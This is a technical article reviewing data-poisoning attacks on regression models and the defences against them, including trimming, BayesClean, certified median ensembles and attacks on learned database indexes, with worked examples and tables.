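The four data sets cover Lending Club loans, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of household appliances. The first group of tests compares three defences (TRIM, Huber regression and SEVER) with an undefended regression. SEVER, which dates from 2019, scores each case based on its gradient and removes the cases whose gradients stand out most. In linear regression, a case's gradient is its residual times its input.

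The measure of success is the percentage by which a defence reduces the mean squared error on clean test data. A negative figure means that the error would have been lower with no defence.

Some defences helped only while the poisoned share was low, for instance below 15%, and raised the error at higher shares, even against the adversary who ignores detection. Huber regression did poorly at every level of stealth on every data set except the appliances data. When the adversary put nearly all the weight on stealth, most defences gave worse predictions than no defence.

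An adversary who hides poisoned cases by keeping them close to the clean ones does less damage to an undefended regression. Small neural networks trained on the loan and heart data were more vulnerable than linear regression, and the defences helped them even less on the loan data.

In 2018, TRIM had kept the error within 1% of the clean value, and one of the data sets then also came from Lending Club. The two experiments differ in how the defences were set as well as in stealth. Jagielski and colleagues gave TRIM the true number of false cases, whereas Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set TRIM and SEVER to reject 40% of the data at every poisoning rate. That is far too much when few cases are false, and at a poisoning rate of 45% it necessarily leaves some false cases in the data. The negative results therefore combine the effects of stealth and of a badly set defence.

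In a small artificial example with one input, a true slope of 0.8 and noise with a standard deviation of 1.2, TRIM was given the number of false cases. It still began to keep some of them once they made up about 24% of the data.

### Why a defence can do worse than nothing

An attack that changes only the responses shows how this happens. Suppose a regression with an intercept is fitted to a large sample with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and an adversary sets a random 20% of the responses exactly σ above the true fit. These responses look ordinary, since 32% of honest responses are further from the true fit.

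Least squares places the intercept 0.2σ too high and leaves the slopes unchanged. The false responses are now only 0.8σ from the fit, while many low honest responses are much further away. If the analyst trims 40% of the cases, most of those discarded are low honest responses. The refit therefore moves up, closer to the false responses, and trimming keeps all of them from the second round onwards. The fit settles 0.70σ too high.

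| Method | Error in the intercept | Change in squared prediction error, against least squares |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.20σ | – |
| Huber regression, threshold 1.345σ | 0.23σ | +1% |
| Median regression | 0.32σ | +6% |
| Trimming 20%, the true share | 0.44σ | +15% |
| Trimming 40% | 0.70σ | +43% |

Every robust method in the table does worse than least squares. They give less influence to large residuals, but here the largest residuals belong to uncorrupted cases, whose errors would otherwise cancel. Trimming the correct share of cases reduces the harm but doesn't remove it.

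If the false responses are instead 20σ too high, least squares is wrong by 4σ, while trimming discards all the false responses in the first round and converges to the true fit. Trimming helps when the corruptions are much larger than the noise and hurts when they are about the same size as the noise.

These results are consistent with the guarantees for trimming, which do not imply an improvement on least squares when the corruptions are no larger than σ. In that case the Cauchy-Schwarz bound already limits the shift in the least-squares fit, because the cap $M$ equals σ. The shift still grows with the corrupted fraction. With Gaussian inputs, an adversary who chooses which responses to move by σ can shift the fit by 0.35σ at 20% corruption and 0.60σ at 45%.

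Trimming also increases the variance of the coefficients on clean data. With Gaussian noise, discarding the 40% of cases with the largest residuals increases it as much as losing 87% of the cases at random. The following estimates apply this result to the four data sets without poisoning.

| Data set | Training cases | Inputs | Rise in squared prediction error from trimming 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
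| Boston house prices | 253 | 13 | 35% |
| Loans | 3,361 | 88 | 17% |
| Heart disease | 1,599 | 28 | 12% |
| Appliances | 9,868 | 16 | 1% |

These figures suggest that a defence set to reject 40% is at a disadvantage on the smaller data sets even without an attack. They are only a guide, because Carnerero-Cano and colleagues stopped their fits after 30 to 70 steps of gradient descent, which changes how much noise the coefficients absorb.

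False inputs make the problem worse, because false cases with high leverage pull the fit towards them, which leaves them with small residuals. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues similarly explain that TRIM fails when many cases are false because the fit has moved so far that clean cases have larger errors than poisoned ones, so TRIM discards the clean cases.

In theory, defences that rely on the training data alone can do little at the highest corruption rates. Even with clean Gaussian inputs, an adversary who chooses which 45% of responses to corrupt can force an error of 6.3σ on every such method.

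### BayesClean

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose a defence that doesn't need to know the poisoned share. BayesClean fits a Bayesian linear regression, which treats the coefficients as uncertain and gives each prediction its own variance:

$$\sigma_*^2 = \hat\sigma^2 + x^\top \Sigma_{\text{post}}\,x .$$

The first term is the estimated noise variance, and the second reflects the remaining uncertainty about the coefficients, with $\Sigma_{\text{post}}$ as their covariance given the data. BayesClean keeps the cases whose responses lie within half of $\sigma_*$ of the prediction, rejects those more than 1.5 times $\sigma_*$ away, and flags the cases in between for inspection. In the experiments, it rejected the flagged cases too. (This follows the paper's description in words. Its printed formula compares absolute values of responses and predictions, which is a different rule.)

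Poisoned cases that disagree with the clean ones raise the estimated noise variance and widen the band. The number of rejected cases therefore varies with the data, and the same two limits can be used for every data set and poisoning rate.

In the artificial example, BayesClean still filtered out the poisoned cases when they made up 30% of the data, whereas TRIM began to fail at 24%. On the real data, BayesClean's benefit was steadier than that of TRIM, SEVER and Proda, and it sometimes grew with the poisoned share. BayesClean was competitive at low shares and outperformed most other defences once the share exceeded roughly 20% to 30%, even against stealthy attacks. Neural networks were harder to protect, and the defences often made the networks' predictions worse.

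The narrow band also limits how much BayesClean can repair the fit. On clean data with Gaussian noise, the band keeps only 38% of the cases. In the example with 20% of responses set σ too high, it excludes every false response, but the refitted intercept is 0.18σ too high, compared with 0.20σ for least squares. This is because the band is centred on the poisoned fit and also determines which honest responses remain. Since the band is narrow, those responses are spread almost evenly across it, so their average stays close to its centre.

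The comparison also included DUTI, a defence that uses a small set of cases known to be clean. It performed well except on the Boston house prices, where it had only 8 clean cases for a regression with 13 inputs. That shortage may explain the failure.

### Guaranteeing individual predictions

A defence that withstands every known attack may still fail against a new one. Certified methods avoid this problem by proving that no attack of a given size can move a particular prediction beyond a chosen limit.

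Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, divide the training data into an odd number $T$ of separate blocks and train one model on each. The final prediction is the median of their predictions. A fixed rule assigns each case to its block, so inserting or deleting a case affects only one model.

Suppose that $m$ of the models predict at most some limit $\xi$. The median stays at or below $\xi$ as long as at least $(T+1)/2$ models do. In the worst case, each inserted or deleted case pushes one model above the limit, so the prediction is safe against

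$$R = m-\frac{T+1}{2}$$

changes. If a review site trains 101 models and 90 of them predict a rating of at most 4 stars, then $R = 90-51 = 39$. After 39 insertions or deletions, at least 51 models still predict at most 4 stars. The same argument gives a lower limit, and a guarantee for a whole range uses the smaller of the two values of $R$.

The proof requires no assumptions about the inputs, the noise or the type of model, and it also covers false inputs. Altering a response counts as one deletion and one insertion. If the rule assigns cases by their inputs alone, the deletion and insertion fall in the same block, and the guarantee in the example covers 39 false responses. If the rule also uses the response, the altered case may move to another block and affect two models, so the guarantee covers only 19.

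The guarantee also applies when the poisoning has already happened. If the recorded data differ from the clean data by at most 39 insertions and deletions, a median trained on the clean data would also have been at most 4 stars. The certificate limits how far tampering can move the prediction but doesn't guarantee that the prediction is accurate.

However, each model is trained on very little data. Because $R$ is at most $(T-1)/2$, tolerating changes equal in number to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the cases requires more than $2\varepsilon n$ models, each trained on fewer than $1/(2\varepsilon)$ cases on average. The limit is 50 cases for 1% and about 12 for 4%, regardless of the total amount of data. Fifty cases are too few to determine the coefficients of a linear regression on the loan data, which has 88 inputs.

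Hammoudeh and Lowd relax this limit by noticing that a single change often cannot push a model past $\xi$. If each of the 90 models needs at least three changes, an adversary must make at least 120 changes to push 40 of them past $\xi$ and move the median, so $R$ rises from 39 to 119. They also let the blocks overlap. In their experiments on regression and classification data, the methods guaranteed up to 50% of test predictions when 1% of the training data was corrupt, and up to 30% when 4% was.

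Methods that split the data may also have to train and store thousands of models, and may need thousands of times more data than a single model, according to *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024). The paper also mentions a 2020 certificate for linear models, which works by adding random noise and covers changes to the responses whose total squared size is limited. For plain least squares, the Cauchy-Schwarz bound on the shift in a prediction already provides a certificate against such changes.

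Later results cast doubt on whether splitting the data helps at all. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) studies classifiers and an adversary who changes only the labels. It measures certified accuracy, the share of test cases with a prediction that is both correct and guaranteed. One model trained on all the data had much higher certified accuracy than an ensemble of the same kind of model trained on separate parts. When the models were kernel regressions, splitting the data into more parts eventually reduced the number of label changes the ensemble could provably tolerate. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, the paper's method could still certify some predictions against 1,000 changed labels, 2% of the training data.

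### Poisoned regressions in database indexes

Some databases use regression to find records. The database keeps its keys in sorted order, and a learned index predicts each key's position (the response) from its value (the input), then searches nearby for the exact place. Larger prediction errors make the search longer, so an adversary who can insert keys can slow the database down.

Inserting one key raises the position of every larger key by one. A single insertion can therefore change nearly all the responses, so the corrupted fraction is a poor measure of this attack. The altered positions are also correct, since the database contains the new key. Trimming would not help, because the index has to find the discarded keys too.

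Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions*, worked out how much damage such insertions can do to a least-squares fit. They proved that an attack proposed in 2022 is optimal for one insertion, which had only been observed empirically. For several insertions, the 2022 attack repeats the best single insertion, and they found cases where this is not optimal. In 3,000 cases small enough to solve exactly, the attack achieved at least 93% of the largest possible mean squared error.

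They also derived an upper limit on the error that any choice of insertions can cause. In the same 3,000 cases, this limit was never more than 9.2% above the true maximum. Computing it takes only slightly longer than reading the keys, so a database operator can find out in advance how much a given number of hostile insertions could raise the error of such a fit.
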